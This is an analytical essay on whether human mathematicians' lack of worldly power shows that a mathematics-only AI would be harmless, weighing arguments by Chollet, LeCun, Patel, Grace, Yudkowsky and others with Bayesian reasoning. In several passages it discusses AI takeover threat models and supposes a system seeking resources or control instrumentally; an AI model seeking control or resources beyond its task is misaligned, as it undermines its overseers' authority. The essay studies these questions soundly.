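# Human mathematicians as evidence on whether mathematical skill converts into worldly power

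## What counts as mathematical skill and what counts as power

The inertness assumption is the claim that a mathematics-only AI system could neither gain a strategic advantage for itself nor give one to anybody else. Such a system is trained and used only on mathematics, and has no information about people or the physical world. People who find the assumption plausible often appeal to human mathematicians. Extraordinarily gifted mathematicians have existed since antiquity, and very few of them have ruled anything. If their ability brought them so little power, the argument goes, more of it in a machine should bring little too.

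The assumption joins two claims that need different evidence, that the system could gain nothing for itself and that it could give its users no advantage. The first rests on the system's ignorance of the world, since the axioms of arithmetic don't imply that computers, operators or a planet exist. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a proposal based on a similar idea, "STEM AI", which means training a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics, on the ground that a system without a model of human beings would be much worse at tricking them. But the same proposal expects the system to be powerful at solving technical problems, and ignorance of the world doesn't support the second claim. If an operator asks for a fast way to break a cipher and the system finds it, the operator can break the cipher. Even with a bare provability oracle,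 which reports only whether a given statement has a proof, the operator could choose the statements. Sarma and Hay (2017) make a related distinction in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. They hold that flaws in a mathematical question-answering program are not inherently risky while people use it only for mathematics, but may well be dangerous once it is part of a larger system with more general capabilities.

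Mathematical skill is the ability to find and prove results about precisely defined abstract problems, which is narrower than cleverness. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy (1877–1947) called it "one of the most specialized talents" in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the best-known defence of mathematics as a harmless pursuit. He put the odds at a hundred to one that a real mathematician's mathematics will be far better than anything else he can do (Hardy and Cain, *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology*, 2019). If he was right, the human record shows what this one talent brings to people who are mostly unremarkable at everything else, which is roughly why it looks relevant to a machine with no other talents.

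### Power, influence, and effect without control

Arguments about whether mathematicians matter in the world tend to run three outcomes together.

Power here means a person's own control over what other people do or over large resources. Paul Painlevé, a French mathematician, had it as prime minister in 1917 and again in 1925, whether or not his theorems helped him into office. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* separates power that a person has in himself from power that others grant, and compares the granted kind to holding a key. A rich man, for example, is powerful because banks and companies respond to his passwords and his signature. Mathematical skill is of the first kind, while a premiership or a fortune is of the second. So a mathematician who wants power must either be granted it by others or find a way to gain it by skill alone, like the essay's example of a hacker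 who breaks a cryptosystem.

Influence means changing the decisions of people in power without holding power oneself. Albert Einstein, a physicist whom Hardy counted among the real mathematicians, signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might pursue one. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee that October. Einstein held no office and never worked on the bomb, and his letter received attention more because of his fame than because of any theorem.

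A mathematician can also have effect without control, when a result changes the world but its author does not decide how others use it. In 1908 the geneticist Reginald Punnett asked Hardy why a dominant trait does not spread through a population until three people in four show it. Punnett knew that Hardy had no interest in genetics, so he put the question in mathematical form. The answer takes a few lines. If a gene has two forms with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1, random mating produces the three possible pairings in the proportions p², 2pq and q², and in the absence of other forces those proportions stay the same from one generation to the next. Geneticists still use this result, the Hardy–Weinberg law. If one person in 10,000 has a recessive disease, for example, then q² is 1/10,000, q is 1/100, and the share of healthy carriers, 2pq, is about one person in fifty. Hardy never directed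 any of this work, and Cain, in his commentary in Hardy and Cain, doubts that Hardy knew how famous the law had become.

It can therefore be true both that mathematicians have no power and that the modern world depends on their theorems. The inertness assumption is stronger than the claim that mathematicians have no power, because it also denies that the system could give others an advantage. Examples of powerless mathematicians do not establish this second claim.

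### The steps of conversion

Conversion is the series of steps by which mathematical skill yields power, influence or effect. A mathematical result can give someone an advantage over a rival only if the first three conditions below hold. The fourth determines who benefits.

1. The problem must be one that somebody can state mathematically. Punnett did this for Hardy. Much of what rulers worry about, such as which general will stay loyal, has no useful mathematical statement, and there the best mathematician alive has no special edge.

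2. The solution must be one that rivals lack. A published theorem belongs to everybody. Keeping quiet may not help either, since others can find the same thing: the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg reached the genetic law independently in the same year as Hardy. Where secrecy does hold, it can be worth a great deal. The Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, whose remarks to The Times reached Romanian readers in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, observed that anyone who had already broken the common encryption methods would do best to stay silent and use the break to gain access.

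3. Someone must be able to act on the solution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge, from affordances, the ability to act in the world, and from goal-directedness. A solver may have the first and neither of the others. The solution may also be too weak to act on. P versus NP, a famous open problem, asks whether every puzzle with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of solution. A proof that it does would seem to doom encryption, but analysts at the brokerage K33, in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), point out that such a proof might not tell anyone how to build the method, and that the method might take too long to run.

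4. Someone decides how the solution is used. Often this is a patron: the state, firm or person that supplies a mathematician with data, staff and authority and acts on the results. When the work is public, it may be a stranger. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a mathematician whose constructions already serve in epidemic modelling, and have helped to inspire a theory that may matter for AI safety, weighs his options. He could try to nudge powerful mathematics toward good uses, keep away from it, or let history sort out the uses. He rejects the last as an evasion of responsibility and wavers between the other two. "Nudge" seems a fair word for what remains to an author after publication.

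The mathematician has power if he makes the fourth decision and has the means to carry it out. He has influence if he sways the person who makes it. If strangers make it without him, he has had an effect but did not control it.

### Hardy's claim and what became of it

Hardy wrote in the *Apology* that he had "never done anything 'useful'" and that no discovery of his was likely to make the least difference to the comfort of the world. He also wrote of his field that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that "it seems very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years". An earlier version of the second passage, in a Cambridge student magazine in January 1940, also listed quantum mechanics. The *Apology* omits it from that sentence but still counts it among the useless subjects elsewhere.

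Hardy distinguished "real" mathematics, which has lasting beauty, from "trivial" mathematics, which is useful but dull, and he agreed that the trivial kind has many applications in war and facilitates it. He found it hard to call ballistics trivial, because its technique is elaborate, but he refused to count it as real. In the magazine article he conceded that real mathematicians bear some indirect responsibility, because gunnery experts and aeroplane designers need mathematical training and the best training is in real mathematics. This implies that mathematical skill has military uses even when the theorems have none.

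Hardy's claim about himself was already doubtful in 1940, because he had published his genetic law in 1908. Number theory took longer to prove useful. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used it to devise a way for two parties to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, independently found essentially the same method in 1977, now called RSA after their initials.

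The receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. He keeps another number, d, private, chosen so that ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To send a message, written as a number m smaller than n, the sender raises m to the power e, divides by n and sends the remainder. The receiver raises that remainder to the power d and divides by n again, and the new remainder is m. An eavesdropper who could split n into p and q could work out d, but as Digi24 explains, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, while the reverse calculation may be extremely hard.

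A theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763 guarantees that m comes back. It extends one that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. Fermat and Euler are the first two names in Hardy's list of real mathematicians. RSA came more than three centuries after Fermat's statement. The first step of conversion had to wait until people had computers, networks and a need to send secrets to strangers. As for warlike purposes, the United States controlled the export of most encryption software under its munitions list until 1996.

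Control over RSA encryption went to people who came late in its development. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded a company to sell it, so for some years they had a say in who used it. Cocks had found the method first, but official secrecy barred him from telling outsiders. Fermat and Euler, whose number theory it relies on, had died long before.

With relativity, the dates are closer together but the causal link is looser. Einstein published the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's equation, E = mc², to account for the energy released. In March 1940, four months before Hardy dated his preface, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls advised the British government in a secret memorandum that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could make a bomb. The United States dropped two atomic bombs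 on Japan in August 1945. Relativity's role in the bomb was limited. The equation explains where the energy comes from, but physicists could measure that energy directly, and the weapon's design depended on the behaviour of neutrons. Satellite navigation depends on relativity more directly. The American military began launching GPS satellites in 1978, and relativity makes their clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level. Light travels some 11 kilometres in that time, so without a correction the system would be useless for navigation or missile guidance.

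Plus, a popular mathematics magazine, judges Hardy "very wrong" about the purity of number theory and says he took pride in its lack of applications. Cain disagrees with such readings, and in his essay on the book's legacy in Hardy and Cain he collects twenty quotations that he thinks misrepresent Hardy. He argues that Hardy took comfort rather than pride in uselessness and treated it as an accident of his time. Hardy himself wrote of the useless parts of mathematics, "Time may change all this." Cain thinks Hardy erred only about how likely military uses were and how soon they would come. The text supports Cain, and for number theory even Hardy's timing was fairly accurate, since thirty-three years are arguably "many years". But this makes Hardy's view poor evidence for the inertness assumption, because he described how things stood in 1940 and did not argue that mathematics is harmless by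 nature.

### The problem of selected examples

Hardy also wrote that it was very hard to find a first-rate mathematician who had given up the subject and reached first-rate distinction in another field. His best candidate was Pascal. The astronomer H. C. Plummer replied in December 1941 by listing Descartes, Pascal, Barrow, Wren, Newton and Leibniz. These examples don't settle much, because each man chose from the names he could remember. Judging whether mathematical skill converts into power requires a base rate, the frequency of that outcome among all mathematicians, including those nobody remembers.

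A mathematician who advised a president or made a fortune gets a biography, while one who proved good theorems and taught for forty years mostly does not, so famous cases make the conversion of skill into power look more common than it is. Other omissions make it look less common. Christopher Wren was a professor of astronomy and an able geometer, but people remember him as an architect and don't count him as a mathematician. Those who left mathematics at twenty-two aren't counted either. Hardy said he had never heard of a really plausible example of a young man who would have been first-rate had he stayed, but it is hard to see how he could have recognised one. Plummer noticed that scholarships and fellowships in Hardy's England made it easy to enter mathematics but provided few ways to leave it for another career. Where that is so, the shortage of mathematicians in other careers may be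 due more to these arrangements than to the mathematicians' abilities.

Even theorems can be credited to the wrong person. Charles Haros proved a result about fractions fourteen years before the geologist John Farey noted it without proof, but the sequences it describes are named after Farey. Mathematicians track priority unusually carefully, so records of who quietly helped a ministry are likely to be much worse.

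Secrecy hides successes in particular, because people have reason to conceal a solution that gives them an advantage. A survey of the uses of number theory in 1975 would have missed Clifford Cocks's classified work on public-key encryption. The Polish mathematicians who first broke the German Enigma cipher waited decades for public credit.

The same difficulty has come up with AI systems. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, worked out with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Block reports that independent researchers have checked the proof by computer and that academic review continues. K33's analysts say the proof provides no way to attack encryption, but some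 experts suspect that other results might. According to 444's *Globális káosz jöhet* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has spoken of credible reports that the strongest models have made progress on problems important to encryption. Digi24 reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London thought it likely that AI companies were hiding such work or selling it to the government, because they had published so much mathematics and none of it on encryption. He may be right, but companies that had made no progress on encryption would also have published nothing about it.

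Researchers can avoid overlooking forgotten people by choosing the group before anyone knows how its members will turn out, as cohort studies of gifted children do. They can't account for secret work until archives open, which took twenty-four years in Cocks's case.

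## The view that great intelligence brings little power

People who hold this view give different reasons. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, thinks a person's surroundings limit what a good brain can do. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks clever people have no special wish to dominate. Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer and essayist, thinks power comes from the authority and trust that other people grant. All three write about intelligence in general or about scientists, not mathematicians in particular. If they are right about intelligence, the narrower talent that Hardy described should bring even less power. But finding that mathematicians lack power wouldn't prove them right about intelligence, because mathematicians might lack power only because their talent is narrow.

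### Surroundings as the limit

Chollet argued against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI system slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better system, which would design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. His essay appeared on 27 November 2017 as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but his website now lists it under a milder title, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion".

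Chollet argues that if "the gears of your brain" decided how well you solve problems, the rare people with IQs far outside the normal range would live extraordinary lives, solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "take over the world". In practice they don't, he says, so something other than the brain must be holding them back. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay at length to dispute it. Yudkowsky replies that differences among human beings are too small to show what a very different mind could do.

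Chollet thinks that surroundings limit what gifted people can achieve. A person of great potential ten thousand years ago would have grown up with one language of perhaps 5,000 words, no writing and few intellectual challenges. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. Modern surroundings are richer, but he thinks they still limit us more than our brains do. He also thinks that most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, computers, science and mathematics. So he expects that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more in today's world than a smart person does.

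Chollet says that people of exceptional IQ neither solve major outstanding problems nor gain exceptional control over their environment. The record of mathematicians supports the second claim better than the first, because some of them do solve such problems. Andrew Wiles, for instance, completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. He relied heavily on other people's mathematics, as Chollet would expect, but thousands of others had access to the same work. Wiles did not, however, gain control over much beyond his own research.

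His conclusion is also more modest than the phrase "take over the world" suggests. He denies that exceptional intelligence alone gives anyone "proportionally exceptional power over your circumstances". On this view, intelligence could still give someone a good deal of power, as long as that power is less than proportionate or the person also has other advantages.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, compares two people in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob, an average American, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from intelligence, but mostly other people's. The differences that intelligence makes within one society also seem small to her. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more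 than people of average IQ, or about $200 to $600 a point. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average, and she writes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

This evidence is fairly weak. About one person in fifty has an IQ of 130 or more, so the income figures are poor evidence about a talent that occurs once in a million, and income isn't the same as power. Mensa is a social club that people join after passing a test, and it wasn't founded to run anything. These objections don't affect Grace's more general point. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help a person gain power, and she knows of no reason why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh differences in all of these.

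She also anticipates Yudkowsky's reply that people are too alike for such comparisons to mean much. In chess, she notes, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst. The gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, though Grace admits this is a guess from an online forum. On these numbers, the human range is wide compared with what lies below it. Computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur level to beating the world champion. None of these figures measures how much room there is above the best human players.

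### Chollet's position in 2026

Chollet has since shifted his emphasis to a limit on intelligence itself. In posts of March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith reproduces in his newsletter Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The blogger Alex Towell, who disputes the idea in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains the phrase as efficiency in turning experience into models that work in new situations. Chollet doesn't mean conversion into power. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He grants that smart people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, working memory and recall, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

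Chollet's two arguments call for different evidence. In 2017 he argued that a better brain would gain little without better surroundings, citing the powerlessness of gifted people. In 2026 he argues that brains can't get very much better at learning from experience. A mathematician who became a dictator would count against the 2017 essay but would hardly affect the 2026 posts. Towell objects to the part about tools, arguing that a notebook can store five hundred quantities but its owner still can't think about how all of them interact at once.

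Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier about certain kinds of thinking. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that on the question of where to have lunch Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man. Noahpinion also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome is chance. If contests for power also depend heavily on chance, a mathematician's advantage would mostly disappear in them, which would explain why people with an enormous lead in mathematics gain so little political power from it.

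### Ability and ambition

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a piece for Scientific American, LeCun (2019) argues that the impulse to dominate others comes from a survival instinct, which AI lacks because it never had to evolve. In a 2023 interview with the Financial Times, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", even in humans. If the smartest people had wanted to dominate others, he said, Einstein and other scientists "would have been both rich and powerful, and they were neither" (from a report of the interview reproduced in Thought Shrapnel's *AI, domination, and moral character*).

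LeCun's argument relies on the unstated premise that intelligence is rather good at obtaining power, which is close to the opposite of what Chollet and Patel believe. Unless a man as clever as Einstein would have got riches and power by trying, his lack of them does not show that he did not want them. He might have wanted to rule and not known how.

What people know of Einstein's life fits LeCun's conclusion reasonably well. In 1952 the Israeli government offered him the country's presidency, a largely ceremonial office, and he declined. But he explained that he lacked the aptitude and experience for dealing with people, which fits Patel's account at least as well. Grigori Perelman, the Russian mathematician who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces, is a clearer example of indifference. In 2010 he turned down a million-dollar prize for the proof. Still,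 people remember these two refusals because refusing is unusual.

LeCun's general claim also predicts less than his example suggests. If intelligence has nothing to do with the desire to dominate, mathematicians should want power about as often as anyone else. A profession with many thousands of members would include plenty of ambitious people, and their careers would be a much better test of whether intelligence brings power than Einstein's.

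In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) expect AI to work for scientists as "a staff of diligent research assistants" for a long time. LeCun argues in a 2026 interview that even if the systems are better at research than the scientists who direct them, "we will still be their boss". He compares the arrangement to a professor supervising a doctoral student, except that the student is eventually supposed to become independent. This argument depends on people keeping the authority to decide what the systems work on, and a machine's lack of instincts doesn't guarantee that. A system can also seek control without any instinct for it, just as a mathematician who cares only about one conjecture still wants grants and computer time because they help him settle it.

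### Authority, trust and the advantage of groups

Patel (2026) begins *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* by recalling a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent man in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that, by this definition, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition had made intelligence mean power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it, since "the physicists are not running the world," as Patel writes.

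He suspects that extreme power may be even less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. Studies of gifted children who have since grown up can help check this guess. Even if he is right, intelligence could still help considerably, since reaching the top may require several rare qualities at once.

Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Outside games, he says, power is mostly "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you". An American president has power because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls this kind of power granted power, and being good at abstract reasoning doesn't make anyone grant it. Patel thinks that training AI to be very good at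 valuable tasks such as coding does little to produce a politician's talents, though he doesn't claim that machines could never acquire them.

The other half of Patel's argument concerns groups, where he gives intelligence a much larger role. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly related to his own income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does. Patel explains the difference by spillovers, the benefits that one person's intelligence brings to others. Smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can coordinate to build things like space shuttles. His example is Richard Trevithick, the British engineer who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain gain an empire.

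Jones's comparison doesn't establish spillovers, because averaging over many people strengthens a correlation even without them. Suppose that test scores explain a tenth of the variance in people's incomes and luck explains the rest. The correlation between score and income is then the square root of 0.1, or about 0.3. If each person's luck is independent of everyone else's, it cancels out almost completely in the average of millions of people. Nations with different average scores would then show a nearly perfect correlation between average score and average income, even if nobody's intelligence helped anyone else. Testing for spillovers means checking whether an extra point of average IQ raises a nation's income by more than an extra point raises one person's wage. Some of the causation may also run the other way, since rich countries can pay for the schooling and nutrition that raise test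 scores.

Other steam engineers fared better than Trevithick. James Watt died rich. His business partner, Matthew Boulton, had capital and a factory, and Parliament had extended Watt's patent to 1800. The comparison arguably supports Patel, because these advantages came from other people. It also shows that an inventor with the right backing can keep a good share of what his work earns.

Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. The mathematician John von Neumann joined it, but that "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She argues that someone twice as clever as everybody else gets a larger share of what society already makes, not technology that is twice as good. She therefore expects AI systems that are somewhat better than people to sell their work as people do, with the proceeds going to the systems'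 owners.

But Grace describes an exception in a footnote, using mathematics as her example. If several people can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten, then human society as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI system that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it can do something that all people together can't. Extra staff can build a bomb faster, but they may not help with a proof that none of them can find alone. Mathematicians do sometimes accomplish together what none could alone. About a hundred of them shared the work of classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. But where the exception holds, if one state had the first AI system that could break a cipher, its rivals couldn't catch up by hiring any number of human mathematicians.

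LeCun is sceptical of lone discoveries. In a discussion with Manyika about secrecy in research, he says that a problem someone can solve in secret "probably was not that difficult to begin with". Even if he is right, Clifford Cocks's encryption method shows that a result found in secret can still be important.

Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone in ordinary commercial ways, and that no single AI will outthink the world. He doesn't expect this to happen slowly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports his later argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI models improved very suddenly, and may speed up in the same way. A commenter on Patel's essay points out that thousands of copies of one AI system would themselves be a group.

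Patel's account supports the inertness assumption less than a quotation about physicists suggests. It supports the claim that a mathematics-only system could gain nothing for itself, since nobody has granted it authority. But Patel thinks intelligence produces large advantages for others, which counts against the claim that the system could give them none.

### What the versions predict about mathematicians

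None of these writers set out to predict the careers of mathematicians, but their arguments have different consequences for them.

| Version | What should be true of mathematicians | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, in 2017 | Equally gifted people achieve very different things depending on where and when they work | The most gifted regularly gain power whatever their surroundings |
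| LeCun, on Einstein | Few seek power, and those who do usually get it | Many seek power and fail |
| Patel | Those who gain power do so through office, backing or trust, and their countries and employers gain more than they do | Some gain lasting power by calculation alone |
| Grace | Talent brings some advantage, but far less than in proportion | Power rises as steeply as talent |

Chollet and Patel both think the obstacle lies outside the gifted person, but they would disagree about a mathematician with a superb library, fast computers and no allies. Chollet's argument suggests that he should do well, while Patel's suggests that he will remain powerless until somebody trusts him with something.

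LeCun's version is harder to combine with the other two. A person can consistently believe that mathematicians rarely want power and would rarely get it if they tried. But he can't then infer from Einstein's lack of power that Einstein didn't want it, or use people who never sought power as evidence that mathematical skill doesn't convert into it. The informative cases are mathematicians who sought power or wealth. If most of them failed despite trying hard, that is evidence against LeCun's explanation and for Patel's. If most succeeded, the rest may lack power only because they preferred mathematics.

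## The view that human mathematicians are a poor guide to the limits

Even if every mathematician who ever sought power had failed to get it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would regard this as weak evidence about what a much more capable mind could do. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, he says little about how powerful gifted people have been. He mainly disputes that their record shows a limit on minds in general.

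### One brain design

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that Einstein and the other famous geniuses did not have brains 100 times larger than normal, or 10,000 times faster. He also gives a genetic reason why they can't have had much new mental machinery. Suppose a new ability needs ten parts, and half the population has the genes for each part. The chance that one person has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The complete ability turns up so rarely that natural selection hardly favours any single part. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species must therefore be nearly universal, except where it fails to assemble. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, in slightly different sizes and sometimes with bits missing.

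Some writers infer from this that AI systems will pass through the human range very quickly. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander gives two scales of intelligence. On the first, a chimpanzee scores 30, a "village idiot" 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On the second, which he thinks fits evolution better, the same four score 60, 90, 98 and 100. He reasons that evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people, while the difference between an average person and Einstein is just random variation.

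*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by AI Impacts, argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that the range of human ability is narrow. Breaking one random piece can ruin a machine that took years to design. If people differ mostly through small genetic faults, nearly identical brains could perform very differently. Alexander discusses this explanation in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) and worries that it leaves too much out, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

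However, his own dates for the board game Go suggest a fairly wide human range. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start. Eighteen years later, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Programs took about six months to get from professional to champion level, but most of two decades to get from schoolchild to professional level.

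Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet holds even if the human range is wide, because it needs only the weaker claim that the best human mind may be far from the best possible one. If people differ mainly through faults, a genius is roughly someone with unusually few of them, and comparing geniuses with everyone else measures how much those faults reduce ability. It can't show what a larger or differently built brain would add. A participant in the forum discussion *Intelligence is probably not that good* likens it to comparing cheetahs' running speeds, which are all much the same.

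### Chimpanzees and Go

Yudkowsky then asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't apply equally well to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, so an observer who knew only chimpanzees and reasoned as Chollet does might have concluded that no similar animal could reach the Moon. Humans did reach it, though by Yudkowsky's figure they share about 95 percent of their genetic material with chimpanzees. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares describe human brains as broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger.

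The comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares species rather than individuals. Humans reached the Moon through the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its peak and relied on centuries of written mathematics and engineering. Alexander himself grants that lions would tear apart a lone human with no materials. Chollet could accept everything Yudkowsky writes about chimpanzees and still attribute the human advantage to culture. Yudkowsky could answer that chimpanzees also live in groups but have accumulated nothing comparable, so something in individual human brains must make such a culture possible. That seems right, but it supports the idea that better brains could found a better civilisation more than the idea that one better brain could overpower the existing one.

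Yudkowsky has a cleaner example in Go. The original AlphaGo started from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from the rules alone and played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky writes that no human being, "not even John von Neumann", could have reinvented the play of Go alone and gone on to crush the masters. So in Go, the limit was above both the best human player and the accumulated knowledge of all human players. This also counts against Chollet's emphasis on surroundings, since AlphaGo Zero had almost none.

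Yudkowsky uses chess to question how much more a group can do than an individual. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, although they coordinated in an online forum and were led by four strong players. Yudkowsky infers that people often combine their thinking inefficiently. He may be right, but a crowd voting on chess moves is weak evidence about companies and ministries, which divide their work among specialists.

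### The likelihood comparison

Yudkowsky mainly objects that he doesn't see "the strong Bayesian evidence" in the careers of gifted people. He can easily imagine a world where von Neumann is no more impressive than he was in this one, but a mind with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could get a great deal done.

Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Call the record of mathematicians R. Let C be the hypothesis that reasoning far beyond the human level converts well into power, and N the hypothesis that it doesn't. Then:

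odds of C against N after seeing R = odds before × P(R if C) / P(R if N)

If R is about equally probable under both hypotheses, the last fraction is close to 1, and the record should hardly change anyone's mind. Yudkowsky in effect claims that it is close to 1. Whether he is right depends on how reasoning ability would convert into power. If power rose steadily with reasoning ability at every level, the best mathematicians should already be noticeably powerful, and their actual record would be surprising. But we should expect the same record if reasoning brought little power until it was far beyond the human level.

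Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose someone begins with even odds and divides C equally between the two possibilities.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning converts steadily at every level | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| Reasoning converts well only far above the human level | 25% | 80% | 28% |
| Reasoning does not convert well | 50% | 95% | 66% |

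The combined probability that superhuman reasoning converts well falls from a half to about a third, so the record is evidence for Chollet's side, though not very strong. All of the fall comes from the hypothesis of steady conversion, while the other version of C becomes slightly more probable.

A sceptic can fairly object that this version predicts effects only where nobody has been able to observe them. Because human careers can't refute it, they can't support it much either. Anyone who gives it a starting probability as high as 25 percent needs some other reason, which for Yudkowsky has to come from the examples of chimpanzees and AlphaGo Zero.

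The comparison changes again for a system that is good only at mathematics. Yudkowsky's imagined mind has surpassed people in every cognitive talent "and not just the mathy parts". Human mathematicians had ordinary social skills, bodies and knowledge of the world, yet most gained little power. A system with greater mathematical skill but none of these other advantages seems less likely than Yudkowsky's imagined mind to gain power for itself. Whether it could give others an advantage is a separate question, and the relevant evidence is how much mathematicians' patrons gained.

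### Were the geniuses really so powerless?

Scott Aaronson's reply to Chollet is much shorter and disputes the facts. In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, Aaronson paraphrased Chollet as holding that people of stratospheric intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary results, and inserted in brackets "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?". Yudkowsky quotes the three names, then begins his own argument with "More importantly".

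Aaronson's examples, like Wiles's proof, are evidence against the claim about results but much weaker evidence against Chollet's claim about power over one's circumstances. Three famous people are also too few to establish a base rate. Aaronson objected to Chollet's certainty but did not claim to have shown that superhuman AI would be powerful. He thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side was just as unwarranted. He also wrote that he had become more worried about AI, partly because a program had beaten all humans at Go without training on any games played by humans.

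Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay. He thinks that the individuals who profoundly influenced history typically did not do so by intelligence alone, and cites William James Sidis as a sad example of someone whose intelligence did not bring such influence. Sidis entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. But Barak disagrees with Chollet about groups. He thinks a simulated population of merely average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

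Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers go further than Aaronson and say that von Neumann came remarkably close to taking over the world without really trying. He did advise the American government on nuclear weapons, and he ended his career on the five-member commission that ran its atomic programme. But he held that authority because a president appointed him. If he had come close to ruling the world by calculation, that would be evidence that mathematical skill converts steadily into power within the human range, a claim Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on.

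### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares now concede the point about mathematicians almost entirely. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another page of their book's supplement, they respond to the complaint that charismatic politicians and chief executives succeed while nerds "don't run the world" by writing, "We do not dispute this claim." They define intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice. This includes an orator's ability to move a crowd as much as an engineer's ability to design a bridge, because charisma, they note, also comes from the brain.

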